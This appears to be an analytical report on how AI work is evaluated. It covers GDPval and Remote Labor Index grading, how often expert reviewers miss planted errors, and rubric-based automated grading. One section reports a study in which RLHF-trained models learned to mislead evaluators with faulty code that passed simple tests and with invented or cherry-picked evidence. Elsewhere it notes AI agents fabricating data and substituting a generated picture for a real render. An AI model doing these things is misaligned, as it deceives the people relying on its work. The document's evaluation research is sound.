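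The experts with AI took about 23% less time on average than those without it, a speed-up of 1.30. Their work also seems to have been better, since GLM 5.2, an AI system working alone, matched or beat their deliverables about half as often as it did those of the experts without AI. The quality comparison relies on an AI judge. Different people did the two sets of work, so some of the difference in time or quality may come from the people. Still, this evidence doesn't depend on assumed review times or on the rule that a losing draft needs a complete redo.

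OpenAI's formula gives a speed-up of 1.30 for a model with a win rate of about 51%. GPT-5.2 Pro, which had 60% wins and 14% ties in Brand and Burnham's review, would have a speed-up of 1.47, or 1.85 if the professional also accepted ties. Both figures assume the same review time and a run as short as GPT-5's. The experts in the recorded comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so their smaller gain may be due to those models. They may also have used some of the saved time to improve the work, which the formula doesn't account for.

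Zeinali and colleagues also estimate that GLM 5.2 working alone saves 1.64 hours (98 minutes) of expert time per task. They calculate the saving as the expert's time minus the AI's when the AI wins or ties, and as zero when it loses, but leave out the time an expert would need to judge the result. Subtracting GDPval's 109-minute review time turns the saving into a loss of about 11 minutes. This adjustment is rough because the two studies weight tasks differently and a reviewer familiar with the task might need much less than 109 minutes. Running GLM 5.2 cost $1.92 per task, so at GDPval's estimate of $86 per review, checking its work would cost about 45 times as much as producing it.

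## How surface quality and serious errors count in the verdicts

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI let GDPval graders decide how much a wrong figure matters compared with an untidy page, so the graders' written reasons are the best evidence of what they cared about. The team grouped these reasons for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

### What graders wrote when the AI lost

The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they didn't follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files they didn't provide, ignored the data in the input files, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest failures to follow instructions and lost mainly because of formatting errors. GPT-5 and Grok had the fewest accuracy errors, though all four models sometimes made up data or miscalculated.

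Each deliverable got at most one label, so the results show only the main complaint about each. This may partly explain Grok's good record on accuracy. For example, if Grok never delivered a spreadsheet, that counted as an instruction failure, and there were no formulas to check for errors.

The labels also can't include errors that graders didn't notice. A black square in the middle of a page is much easier to spot than a growth rate copied from the wrong year. Formatting problems may therefore make up a larger share of the graders' reasons than of the actual faults in the work.

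### Why the better-looking model scored higher

Claude did best on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 did best on accuracy, which for Patwardhan and colleagues includes following instructions carefully and calculating correctly. Claude had the higher score, with 47.6% wins or ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 38.8%, with 35.5% clear wins. (The 39.0% win rate used to estimate GPT-5's time savings therefore almost certainly includes ties, although the GDPval paper defines it as wins only.)

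The ranking doesn't establish that graders valued looks more than accuracy, though it might suggest it. Graders who cared equally about both would still have preferred Claude if its lead on layout was larger than GPT-5's lead on accuracy. Claude's extra feature for creating files may also have made its spreadsheets and slides more useful, not just more attractive.

Results by file type give some further evidence that presentation affects the verdicts. Claude did best on every type except plain text, where GPT-5 led. The Decoder reports that Claude's win rate was 48% on PowerPoint files and 45% on Excel files, where GPT-5's was 36%. It suggests that layout probably influences reviewers even when the content is no better.

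GPT-5's lead on plain text fits that explanation, because plain text leaves little room for layout. But overall win rates on plain text were low, and Patwardhan and colleagues caution that those tasks tend to come from different occupations. The tasks could simply have been harder, so the lower win rates don't show that models earn undeserved wins with attractive slides.

A preference for polish could also help the human work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares how people and AI agents do the same work, describes human workers adding colour schemes to data sheets and refining fonts without being asked. It cites earlier research that polished formatting makes people trust a worker's expertise and find the work more credible. This preference probably favoured the professionals when AI formatting was poor, but it will increasingly favour the AI as its formatting improves.

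The study also describes a task where polish could hide a serious problem. The AI agents struggled to extract data from images of bills, which people found trivial. Fabrication is a greater concern in the study than computation errors. An invented amount in a neat table looks exactly like a real one, and a grader can find it only by checking the bill.

### What better formatting did for GPT-5

Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a long prompt instructing GPT-5 to check its work, to see how easily they could improve its results. GPT-5 had to convert every page and slide to an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix any it found. It also had to compare the deliverable with the instructions and open the final files to make sure they worked.

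GPT-5 visually inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares in its PDFs disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with "egregious" formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

Besides changing the prompt, the team let GPT-5's workspace fetch data from the web, and had GPT-5 produce four versions of each deliverable and pick the best. Choosing from four versions could improve the content as well as the layout. Patwardhan and colleagues credit the prompt with the 5 points, but they don't report its effect separately from those of the other changes.

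They also describe the prompt as encouraging rigorous checks for correctness. The version printed in their appendix has five mandatory steps, none of which requires GPT-5 to recheck a calculation or a source. Four concern layout or the state of the files, and the other concerns the instructions. The prompt itself therefore probably improved presentation and completeness but had little effect on accuracy.

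Much of that is still a real improvement. If a sentence runs off the edge of a slide, the client can't read it, and someone has to fix the slide before a meeting. Replacing an unusual bullet point with a standard one matters much less. The improvement would be misleading only if graders rewarded changes that made no difference to the client, or if a tidy page made them less likely to notice a wrong number. The experiment can't show whether either happened.

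The 5-point gain is also small compared with the number of losses. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, and about 92% of those losses would remain even if the whole gain came from them. The serious errors still present in 64% of the PowerPoint files may have prevented it from winning more often. Or graders may have named formatting as the main fault in work that would have lost anyway. Chance could also have affected the gain, because a single GDPval score has a margin of error of roughly 3 to 4.5 points, although comparing two runs on the same tasks is more precise.

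An editor could isolate the effect of presentation by repairing the layout of GPT-5's original files without changing any words or numbers, then having new graders compare both versions with the human work. The same test with the numbers corrected and the layout unchanged would measure the effect of accuracy.

### How serious GPT-5's losses were

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals from the same occupations to rate a set of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The middle two percentages in the table come from subtraction.

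| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Model better | The new grader disagrees with the original verdict | 23% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human work is stronger | about 48% |
| Bad | Unfit for use, but not offensive or dangerous | about 26% |
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong | about 3% |

Examples of catastrophic work include insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. In the win-or-tie rate, each of these counts as one loss, the same as a correct report that loses because of its dull layout. Two models could both score 50% even if one lost only because of dull layouts and the other sometimes gave patients dangerous advice.

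If 3% of GPT-5's losses are catastrophic, that is about 1.8% of all its comparisons, or one in 55. GDPval values the average task at $361. If nobody caught the catastrophic deliverables and each cost about $20,000 on average, they would cancel the value of all the work. A wrong diagnosis could cost far more than that, though an insulted customer will usually cost less.

It's hard to tell whether 1.8% is high, because professionals make dangerous mistakes too and nobody has published the same ratings for the human deliverables. Zeinali and colleagues, who also use GDPval's human work as a reference, say they don't assume it is free of errors.

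### Errors in the work that won

The professionals in this second review saw only GPT-5's losses, so nobody went back to check its winning work for serious errors.

The second review gives an idea of how fragile the wins were. If 23% of GPT-5's losses would have been wins with a different grader, that is about 14% of all comparisons. Assuming the first and second graders judged in the same way, about 14% of all comparisons should also be wins that a second grader would have called losses, because it shouldn't matter which grader saw the work first. GPT-5 had clear wins in only 35.5% of comparisons, so a second grader would have reversed about 40% of them.

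Most of these reversals may reflect differences of taste rather than serious errors. But it would be surprising if none of the winning work contained a serious error. Counting only the losses, about 18% of GPT-5 deliverables were bad or catastrophic. If a tenth of the winning and tied work was also unfit for use, the total would be about 22%. If that work was unfit as often as the losing work, the total would be 29%.

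Reviewing only losses also becomes less informative as models improve. It covered up to 61% of GPT-5's comparisons but would cover only 29% of GPT-5.2's, since OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9%. Most of the remaining serious errors could then be in work that nobody reviews.

OpenAI quotes one grader's comment on an especially good GPT-5.2 output. The grader praises its "surprisingly well designed layout" and its advice, then adds that one of the two files still has "some minor errors to correct". The grader thought these errors didn't matter much, and may well have been right. OpenAI chose this single comment for a product announcement, so it is weak evidence of how often graders reason this way. But the win-or-tie rate doesn't record such errors, so someone reading only the score wouldn't know about them.

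A more useful report would give both each model's win-or-tie rate and the share of all its deliverables that graders consider unfit for use. To compare that share with the human one, graders would also need to rate the professionals' work on the same scale.

### Why Remote Labor Index projects failed

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations of AI deliverables. They allowed more than one label per deliverable.

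| Problem | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | Missing components, truncated videos |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty or damaged files, unusable formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Most of these faults are easy to notice. A grader finds an empty file by opening it, and can hear without training that a voice-over sounds robotic. Inconsistencies take longer to find because the grader has to compare several files.

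The shares add up to 113.7%. Mazeika and colleagues write that they gave each deliverable at least one label, so at most about 14% had more than one. This is surprisingly low, since bad work usually has several flaws. It is probably low because graders stopped at the first critical flaw.

None of the four categories specifically covers errors of substance, such as a wrong total or a staircase too steep to build. Some of these presumably fall under poor quality. For example, Mazeika and colleagues mention floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, which is a serious error even if the drawing is neat. But more than a third of deliverables were incomplete, so graders seldom had to look for a subtle mistake to reach the right verdict.

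### A bathroom and a ring

By 2026, some defects had become harder to see. In one project, the client provided an official property plan, site photos and measurements. The client wanted a floor plan with dimensions, furniture options, and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom.

An architect normally makes a render from a 3D model. The software calculates how the modelled room would look from a chosen position, so the picture shows the same walls and fittings as the design. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the Center for AI Safety reports that the picture came from an image generator. The accompanying 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

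The picture alone might have satisfied someone who only wanted ideas for tiles, but for a renovation it could be worse than no picture. An image generator can draw a bath that wouldn't fit between the walls, and a builder can't take measurements from the picture. The client might approve the design and discover the problem after ordering the bath.

The Center for AI Safety notes that to catch the substitution, graders must open the 3D project and inspect its geometry. This isn't difficult with the right software, but the grader has to think of doing it. A grader who judged only the render's appearance would have missed the main defect.

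A client asked for a new 3D model of an engagement ring, replacing its rectangular emerald-cut stone with a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends, and for renders in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety judged Claude Fable 5's work unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded.

To catch this fault, a grader has to open the file and know what good prongs look like. A jeweller would probably notice it sooner than an animator would. More time would help graders with the bathroom, but judging the ring mainly requires a grader from the right trade.

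In both cases, someone noticed the defect. The Center for AI Safety writes that none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it shows, including the ring, would be accepted as finished work. But examples of defects that people caught can't show how many others they missed.

### What the missing error test means for the scores

Neither Patwardhan and colleagues nor Mazeika and colleagues report testing graders with planted errors, so how often the graders missed errors is unknown. The scores therefore can't show that the work graders preferred or accepted was free of serious defects.

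The effect on the Remote Labor Index could be large or negligible. Suppose 24 of an AI system's 240 deliverables look good but have a serious hidden defect, and each grader misses a share *m* of these defects independently. A majority of three will miss the defect with probability

3*m*² − 2*m*³

If *m* is 20%, the majority will wrongly pass two or three of the 24 deliverables. At 50% it will wrongly pass 12, and at 70% about 19. Majority voting helps when graders usually catch a defect, but makes the result worse when they usually miss it. Fable 5 had 38 passes, so 19 false ones would be half its score, unless a hand check caught them.

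GDPval's graders can miss errors in the human work as well as the AI's, so missed errors don't necessarily favour the AI. If graders miss similar numbers in both, the effect on the win-or-tie rate may be small. The rate will be too high if they miss more errors in the AI's work, and too low if they miss more in the human's.

Researchers could test whether graders miss serious errors or notice and forgive them by reusing a few dozen AI deliverables that graders had already preferred. They would put one serious error in each, such as a wrong formula or a missing contract clause, and mix the altered deliverables into ordinary comparisons for new graders. These graders would give their usual verdict and then list every defect they had found.

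## What happens when professional reviewers face known errors

Experimenters can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting some in finished work, such as a changed figure or a deleted clause, without telling the reviewers what they are. Other experiments use errors that an AI made on its own and compare the reviewers' verdicts with a known right answer. In the experiments described here, professionals missed anywhere from about a tenth of the errors to nearly all of them.

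### What the test measures

Reviewers in such a test should also get unaltered work, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would look like a perfect reviewer. Including it also lets experimenters count false alarms (sound work that the reviewer rejects) as well as misses.

Both numbers are necessary to work out how much a review improves the work. If a share *d* of deliverables is defective, and reviewers miss a share *m* of those and reject a share *f* of the sound ones, then the defective share of the work that passes is

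*dm* / (*dm* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*))

If 20% of deliverables are defective, and reviewers miss 40% of the defective ones and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones, then 10% of the accepted deliverables are defective, half the share before review. But 40% of the rejected deliverables are sound.

Unaltered work may contain errors of its own, so a reviewer who flags it isn't always wrong. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which tests an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers, therefore measures misses and false alarms separately. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to count misses. To count false alarms, they judged whether each of 316 problems the system had reported in 60 published papers was real.

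The share of errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on which errors are planted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) sorts planted errors by type and severity. The best AI reviewers found 57% to 73% of the subtle ones, while the weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) uses bugs that break only a professional convention. In one, a program schedules aircraft maintenance when the limits on flying hours and flight cycles have both been reached, although either should be enough. AI reviewers' detection rates on such bugs ranged from 0% to 100%. A good programmer might miss the problem with the maintenance rule, while an aircraft mechanic might spot it at once. Miss rates therefore depend on both the reviewers and the errors, so there is no single rate for "experts".

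### Why preferences can't supply these numbers

A win rate doesn't show how many errors graders missed. Suppose 100 AI spreadsheets each contain a wrong total, and graders prefer 60 of them to the professional's version. The graders may have noticed all 100 errors and still judged 60 of the spreadsheets better, or they may have missed 60 errors and rejected the 40 spreadsheets in which they noticed one. The win rate is 60% either way, but the miss rate is zero in the first case and 60% in the second. The win rate doesn't show false alarms either, because a grader who marks down a correct spreadsheet for an imagined error records only a loss.

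In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. They planted bugs in code to help judge the model's reviews. One reason was that they thought preferences alone would depend partly on style and could overstate the model's performance. They also found that people comparing two reviews agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug to look for.

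The same work shows that one person finding nothing wrong with an answer can be weak evidence that it is sound. OpenAI took ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless". When second annotators rated such answers without help, they gave a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The team then ran CriticGPT on a large set of these answers and asked people to review those in which it flagged a problem. After seeing its critique, reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. The rate was higher partly because CriticGPT had selected the more doubtful answers, but two unaided annotators could easily have agreed that many of those answers were fine.

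### Doctors who check AI advice

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to correct 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. The summary doesn't report how often doctors needlessly edited the 14 sound drafts, though such edits matter little.

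The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the experimenters had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

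The review gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. Subtracting that percentage from 100% gives approximate rates for both kinds of mistake, since a radiologist who gave a wrong rating after a correct suggestion must have overridden the suggestion.

| Experience | Wrong rating after a correct suggestion | Wrong rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
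| Moderately experienced | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

The last column slightly overstates the misses, because some radiologists may have rejected the suggestion and then chosen another wrong category. The most experienced radiologists rejected far more of the wrong suggestions than the least experienced did, without rejecting more of the correct ones. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced gave a wrong rating more than half the time.

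Doctors did better when they had first written down their own answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI system's answer with its cited sources and let them change their own. The errors were the system's own, not planted. Physicians switched to a wrong answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35%) where they had been right and the AI was wrong. They failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of the 171 cases (36%) where they had been wrong and the AI was right. Overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the AI corrected physicians' errors more often than it misled them.

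When physicians judged that at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that no source supported it. The citations may have misled them, but physicians who already found the answer convincing may also have read its sources more generously. The result still suggests that references, which many professional reports contain, can reassure a reviewer even when the conclusion is wrong.

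Pathologists provide some counter-evidence. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which accuracy fell after AI help in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). This is a good result for the system as a whole, but it is weak evidence of how well the pathologists detected errors, because the AI was wrong in only 120 of the observations. Twelve observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. If all 12 are among the 120, the pathologists were misled by about 10% of the AI's errors, which is still much better than the doctors who edited messages did.

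In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples was above or below 25%. They changed a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. Time pressure left the 7% rate about the same but made the resulting errors larger.

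### Reviewers who were told to look for errors

The doctors' main job was to answer a patient or make a diagnosis, so reviewers might do better when their only task is to find errors.

McAleese and colleagues gave code with known bugs to contractors who helped train ChatGPT and had a median of five years' experience with Python. Other contractors had inserted these subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the team didn't strictly enforce this. The reviewers could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per example.

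Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Because the bugs were selected partly for being hard for an AI to find, the comparison, if anything, favored the contractors. But the contractors raised far fewer false alarms and trivial complaints. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself.

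The team attributes the contractors' misses mainly to their making fewer comments, then to missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Longer reviews could lead to more comments, but a reviewer who doesn't know the library won't find the bug with more time. The team also expected that some people could outperform the models, and described the contractors as typical of the ones it employed, not as the best available.

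A more recent test used a much longer piece of work. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe an AI system that carries out research projects and records every step in detail. They had AI write up one project as an academic paper, then altered the paper so that it misreported the work in 36 places. They had discarded errors that an AI model rated easy to find and those that would have been almost impossible to find in the one hour allowed for review. Eight machine-learning researchers then reviewed the paper.

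Four of the reviewers had the paper and the code but no AI tools. Together they reported 21 problems, only one of which matched any of the 36 planted errors, so three of the four found none. The other four could also question an "audit agent", an AI assistant with access to the full record, and they found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. Queen and colleagues emphasise that this is 14 times the first group's average, but the reviewers with the agent still missed about 90% of the planted errors on average.

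The test included no paper without planted errors, so it can't supply a false-alarm rate. The 20 problems the unaided group reported that didn't match planted errors may have been real flaws that the AI introduced on its own. Each group also had only four people, and an hour allows only 100 seconds per planted error, even before counting the time needed to read the paper. But a reviewer needs to find only a few of the 36 errors to conclude that the paper is unreliable, and most of the unaided reviewers found none.

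Another experiment by the same team suggests why. AI auditors received 50 claims from a research report, 25 of them falsified, and had to identify the false ones. Queen and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the share of false claims that an auditor finds with the share of the claims it flags that are actually false. The best auditor scored 0.965 when it had the record of the research, but 0.268 when it had only the report. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.67. Many of the false claims were plausible, and nothing in the report contradicted them.

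GDPval graders are in a similar position when a deliverable depends on work they can't see. If an AI writes in a report that it checked a forecast against three years of sales data, the grader can either believe the claim or spend time repeating the check with the input files.

### When training makes errors harder to see

Errors that experimenters invent may be easier to find than the errors that remain in AI work after training. Many AI developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, the model can learn to produce wrong answers of that kind.

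*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately people judged answers from models before and after RLHF. For questions about long passages, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per answer. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew which answers were correct and paid the evaluators more for correct judgments.

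Training made people approve the models' answers more often but barely made the answers more accurate. On the passage questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. On programming it rose by 18.3 percentage points. After the first version of the training, evaluators chose the wrong one of two possible answers 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

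In a pilot study of the programming task, evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. The trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed harder ones. They were also less readable and had fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. On the passage questions, the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence for its wrong answers.

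The models were small even for 2024, and the evaluators had much less time than a GDPval grader, so the size of the effect may not carry over to professional deliverables, but the mechanism could. If a developer trains a model on experts' preferences between reports, and the experts check the summary and charts but rarely the formulas, training will reward better charts more than correct formulas. A study that planted errors in that model's work would then tend to underestimate how many of the model's own errors the same experts miss.

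The later work by Queen and colleagues suggests that one response is to give reviewers an AI assistant and a record of how the work was done. But reviewers who used the assistant still missed most of the planted errors, at least within an hour.

### Spreadsheets and business reports

These experiments cover doctors, programmers and researchers. They don't cover accountants, analysts or consultants, whose spreadsheets and reports are closer to typical GDPval work.

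*Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) uses a suitable test, a computer chip factory spreadsheet with 12 planted errors, but the reviewers were 20 AI models. The best model found all 12 errors and the worst found four. Several failed to notice that profit formulas left out fixed costs. Researchers could easily give accountants the same spreadsheet, along with an error-free version to count false alarms.

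The evidence on business reports consists only of incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 152 cases in which people failed to catch or repair an AI's error. In 114 of them, the error was in a finished output that looked the same as a correct one. In one case, an academic outside the firm found the errors after the work had been published. In another, Lovable, a company whose AI builds apps, produced a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps were released with this flaw.

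Such a collection shows that errors of this kind get past ordinary checks in real businesses. It can't provide a miss rate, because it leaves out the errors that people caught in time and those that nobody has noticed yet.

### How much three graders help

How well the Remote Labor Index's majority vote protects against hidden defects depends partly on whether its graders all miss the same ones.

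If three graders each miss 40% of defects, independently of one another, a majority misses a given defect 35% of the time and all three miss it 6% of the time. If they all miss the same defects, both figures are 40%. Most real groups are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a quarter of defects are undetectable to all three graders, and each grader independently misses 20% of the rest. Each grader still misses 40% of defects overall, but a majority misses 33% and all three miss 26%.

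| How the misses are distributed | Majority misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 35% | 6% |
| A quarter of defects invisible to everyone | 33% | 26% |
| Entirely shared | 40% | 40% |

The majority column barely changes from row to row, so voting adds little protection when graders miss 40% of defects, whether or not they share blind spots. A third grader is much more useful if a single report of a defect triggers a closer look, because then only the last column matters.

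In the study by Biro and colleagues, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four faulty drafts. The average miss rate implies about 53 misses in total, so the drafts must have had about 13, 13, 13 and 14 misses. A majority of three doctors picked at random from this group would miss a faulty draft about 75% of the time, more often than a single doctor would. All three would miss it about 27% of the time, which is close to what independent misses would produce, so different doctors seem to have missed different drafts. But four drafts are too few to say much about blind spots in general.

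AI reviewers show both patterns. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The systems seem to share a blind spot, so adding more of the same sort might not have helped.

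Acting on a single grader's report leads to more false alarms than waiting for a majority. If each of three graders independently raises a false alarm on 10% of sound deliverables, a majority does so on about 3%, but at least one does so on 27%. The solution is to check the reports before acting on them. A preference is hard to check, but if a grader writes that a total leaves out the last row, someone can open the file and look. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index already collect written reasons, so their teams could do this without any new grading.

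### Whether the results carry over to GDPval

There is good reason to expect GDPval's graders to do better than the doctors, because the professional's deliverable helps them notice omissions. A grader who sees a termination clause in the professional's contract, for example, has a reason to ask why the AI's contract lacks one. The physicians who had already recorded their own answers had a similar advantage, and they resisted wrong advice fairly well.

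GDPval graders also have nothing to gain from accepting the AI's work, whereas a doctor editing an AI-drafted reply to a patient saves time by trusting it. Any error the doctor doesn't correct goes to the patient.

Their time advantage is smaller than it seems, because the 109 minutes for a first sitting cover much more than checking one deliverable. OpenAI's contractors spent about 50 minutes on a single, usually short, piece of code and still caught fewer bugs than the AI critics.

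The human deliverable is also less useful for finding errors of substance. Two good forecasts can differ because they use different assumptions, so a difference between them doesn't show whether either is wrong. To find out, a grader has to trace the numbers, but GDPval graders are asked only to judge which deliverable is better. Most of the researchers who reviewed the altered paper found none of the planted errors, even though they had been explicitly told to look for errors. Graders answering a broader question are unlikely to do much better on errors of this kind.

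So GDPval's graders probably catch most missing parts and obvious contradictions, but miss a substantial share of the errors that take recalculation or research to find. None of the miss rates from the other experiments can be used as the miss rate for GDPval's graders.

A simple model shows how little missed errors might change the GDPval score. Suppose a serious error that the grader notices decides the comparison, and that otherwise (or if the grader notices one on both sides) the AI wins half the time. If graders notice a serious error in a share *a* of the AI deliverables and a share *h* of the human ones, the AI's win rate is

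1/2 + (*h* − *a*) / 2

Suppose 20% of AI deliverables and 10% of human ones contain a serious error. Graders who noticed every error would give the AI a win-or-tie rate of 45%. If they missed 40% of the errors on both sides, the rate would be 47%. If they missed 60% of the AI's errors and 40% of the human's, because the AI's work looked more polished, it would be 49%. Graders would then have missed serious errors in 12% of the AI's deliverables, but the rate would be only four points too high. A win-or-tie rate that looks about right is therefore no evidence that graders are catching the errors.

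The Remote Labor Index is less protected against missed defects, because missing one in the AI's work can turn a failure directly into a pass, and missing one in the human's work doesn't offset that. Its graders are trained to look for typical AI faults, which should help them find those faults. But at launch they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each evaluation. That is closer to the ten minutes Wen and colleagues allowed for a short program than to the hour in which most of the unaided researchers found none of the planted errors.

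## Rubrics and automated graders as substitutes for expert comparison

Expert comparison is slow and expensive, and experts still miss errors, so evaluators have tried replacing the overall verdict with a rubric of narrow questions and the expert with an automated grader. Many newer evaluations do both, with professionals writing the criteria once and an AI model marking every deliverable against them.

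### How experts write a rubric

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for AI projects, built a rubric benchmark that covers investment banking, management consulting, law and primary care medicine. In *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)*, Fennelly, Vidgen and colleagues (2025) describe how 76 experts wrote the benchmark's 200 cases. For each case, an expert wrote a request that would take a professional one to eight hours, supplied source documents, and listed what a good answer should contain. Reviewers sent back or rejected weak cases, and approved 200 of the 300 the experts had started.

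The rubrics have 29 criteria on average, each a statement about the answer that is either true or false. In a sample law case, a client has inherited a musician's estate, and the answer has to establish who first owned the copyright in her recordings. One criterion requires the answer to be a legal memorandum, another limits it to 1,500 words, and a third requires the conclusion that her albums were not "works made for hire", even though her contract calls them that.

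An answer's score is the percentage of criteria it meets. GPT-5 had the highest average, 64.2%.

Grading with a rubric saves expert time, because experts write the criteria once and a model can then mark thousands of answers. Anyone who doubts a score can look up which criteria the answer failed. The marking is also repeatable. When three AI judges each marked the same model's answers three times, each judge's grades matched at least 99.4% of the time. The score also doesn't depend on how well one professional did the task, because no single professional's deliverable serves as the standard.

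### What a list of criteria leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues gave up rubrics for the Remote Labor Index because work can meet every listed criterion and still be poor. An advertisement, for example, can have the right length, the right voice-over and every requested scene, and still look amateurish. The client could add the criterion "looks professional", but marking it would require the same overall judgment that the rubric was supposed to replace. Mazeika and colleagues also found that graders using overall judgment could go straight to a major flaw without working through a long list. A rubric may therefore save little or no time when people do the marking.

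Equal weights can also give a high score to work with serious errors. The law case has 22 criteria, and two of them cover the conclusions about work for hire and first ownership. If the other 20 didn't depend on those conclusions, a memorandum that got both wrong could still score 91%, even though a client who relied on it could lose a lawsuit.

Long answers may also score higher because they have more chances to mention items on the rubric. Fennelly and colleagues warn that badly constructed rubrics can encourage this. Of the 23 models they tested, Qwen 3 235B wrote the longest answers, about 30,000 characters on average, and ranked seventh. GPT-4o wrote the shortest, under 4,000 characters, and ranked 21st. These results don't prove that padding raises scores, because the longer answers may have contained more useful analysis.

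A rubric also lists what the work should include, but its writer can't anticipate every false statement the work might contain. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes one solution. The company runs a version of a legal benchmark by Harvey, which develops AI for lawyers. In Harvey's own studies, when two answers were otherwise thorough, made-up content was a main reason experts preferred one over the other. Artificial Analysis therefore has one AI model list statements that contradict the source documents or have no basis in them, and a second model challenge each item. A deliverable with even one serious invention gets zero, however many criteria it meets. The check doesn't cover citations of case law or statutes, so an invented precedent wouldn't result in a zero.

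Other evaluations use a rubric only for the aspects of the work that suit one. In AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects, Artificial Analysis uses pass-or-fail criteria to check whether the work followed instructions and reached the right conclusions, and pairwise comparisons to judge the depth of analysis and the presentation. This division makes sense, but the judge that marks the criteria doesn't receive the source files that the deliverable cites. It is told to check that citations are "present, specific, and well-formed", so a convincing fake citation would pass.

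### When one failed criterion fails the whole job

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor to Mercor's first benchmark. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created its 480 tasks, which require an AI to work across files and applications. The best score at launch was 24.0%. In Artificial Analysis' version of the benchmark, an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so a memorandum with the wrong conclusion fails even if it meets most of them.

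But this rule makes marking errors matter much more. The rubrics in the Harvey benchmark have a median of 55 criteria. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, and the errors are independent, a flawless deliverable has a 33% chance of passing all 55. A judge that was too generous would pass work with real gaps. Artificial Analysis also reports how many deliverables missed only one or two criteria, which helps readers tell near misses from work that fell far short.

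### How well AI models mark criteria

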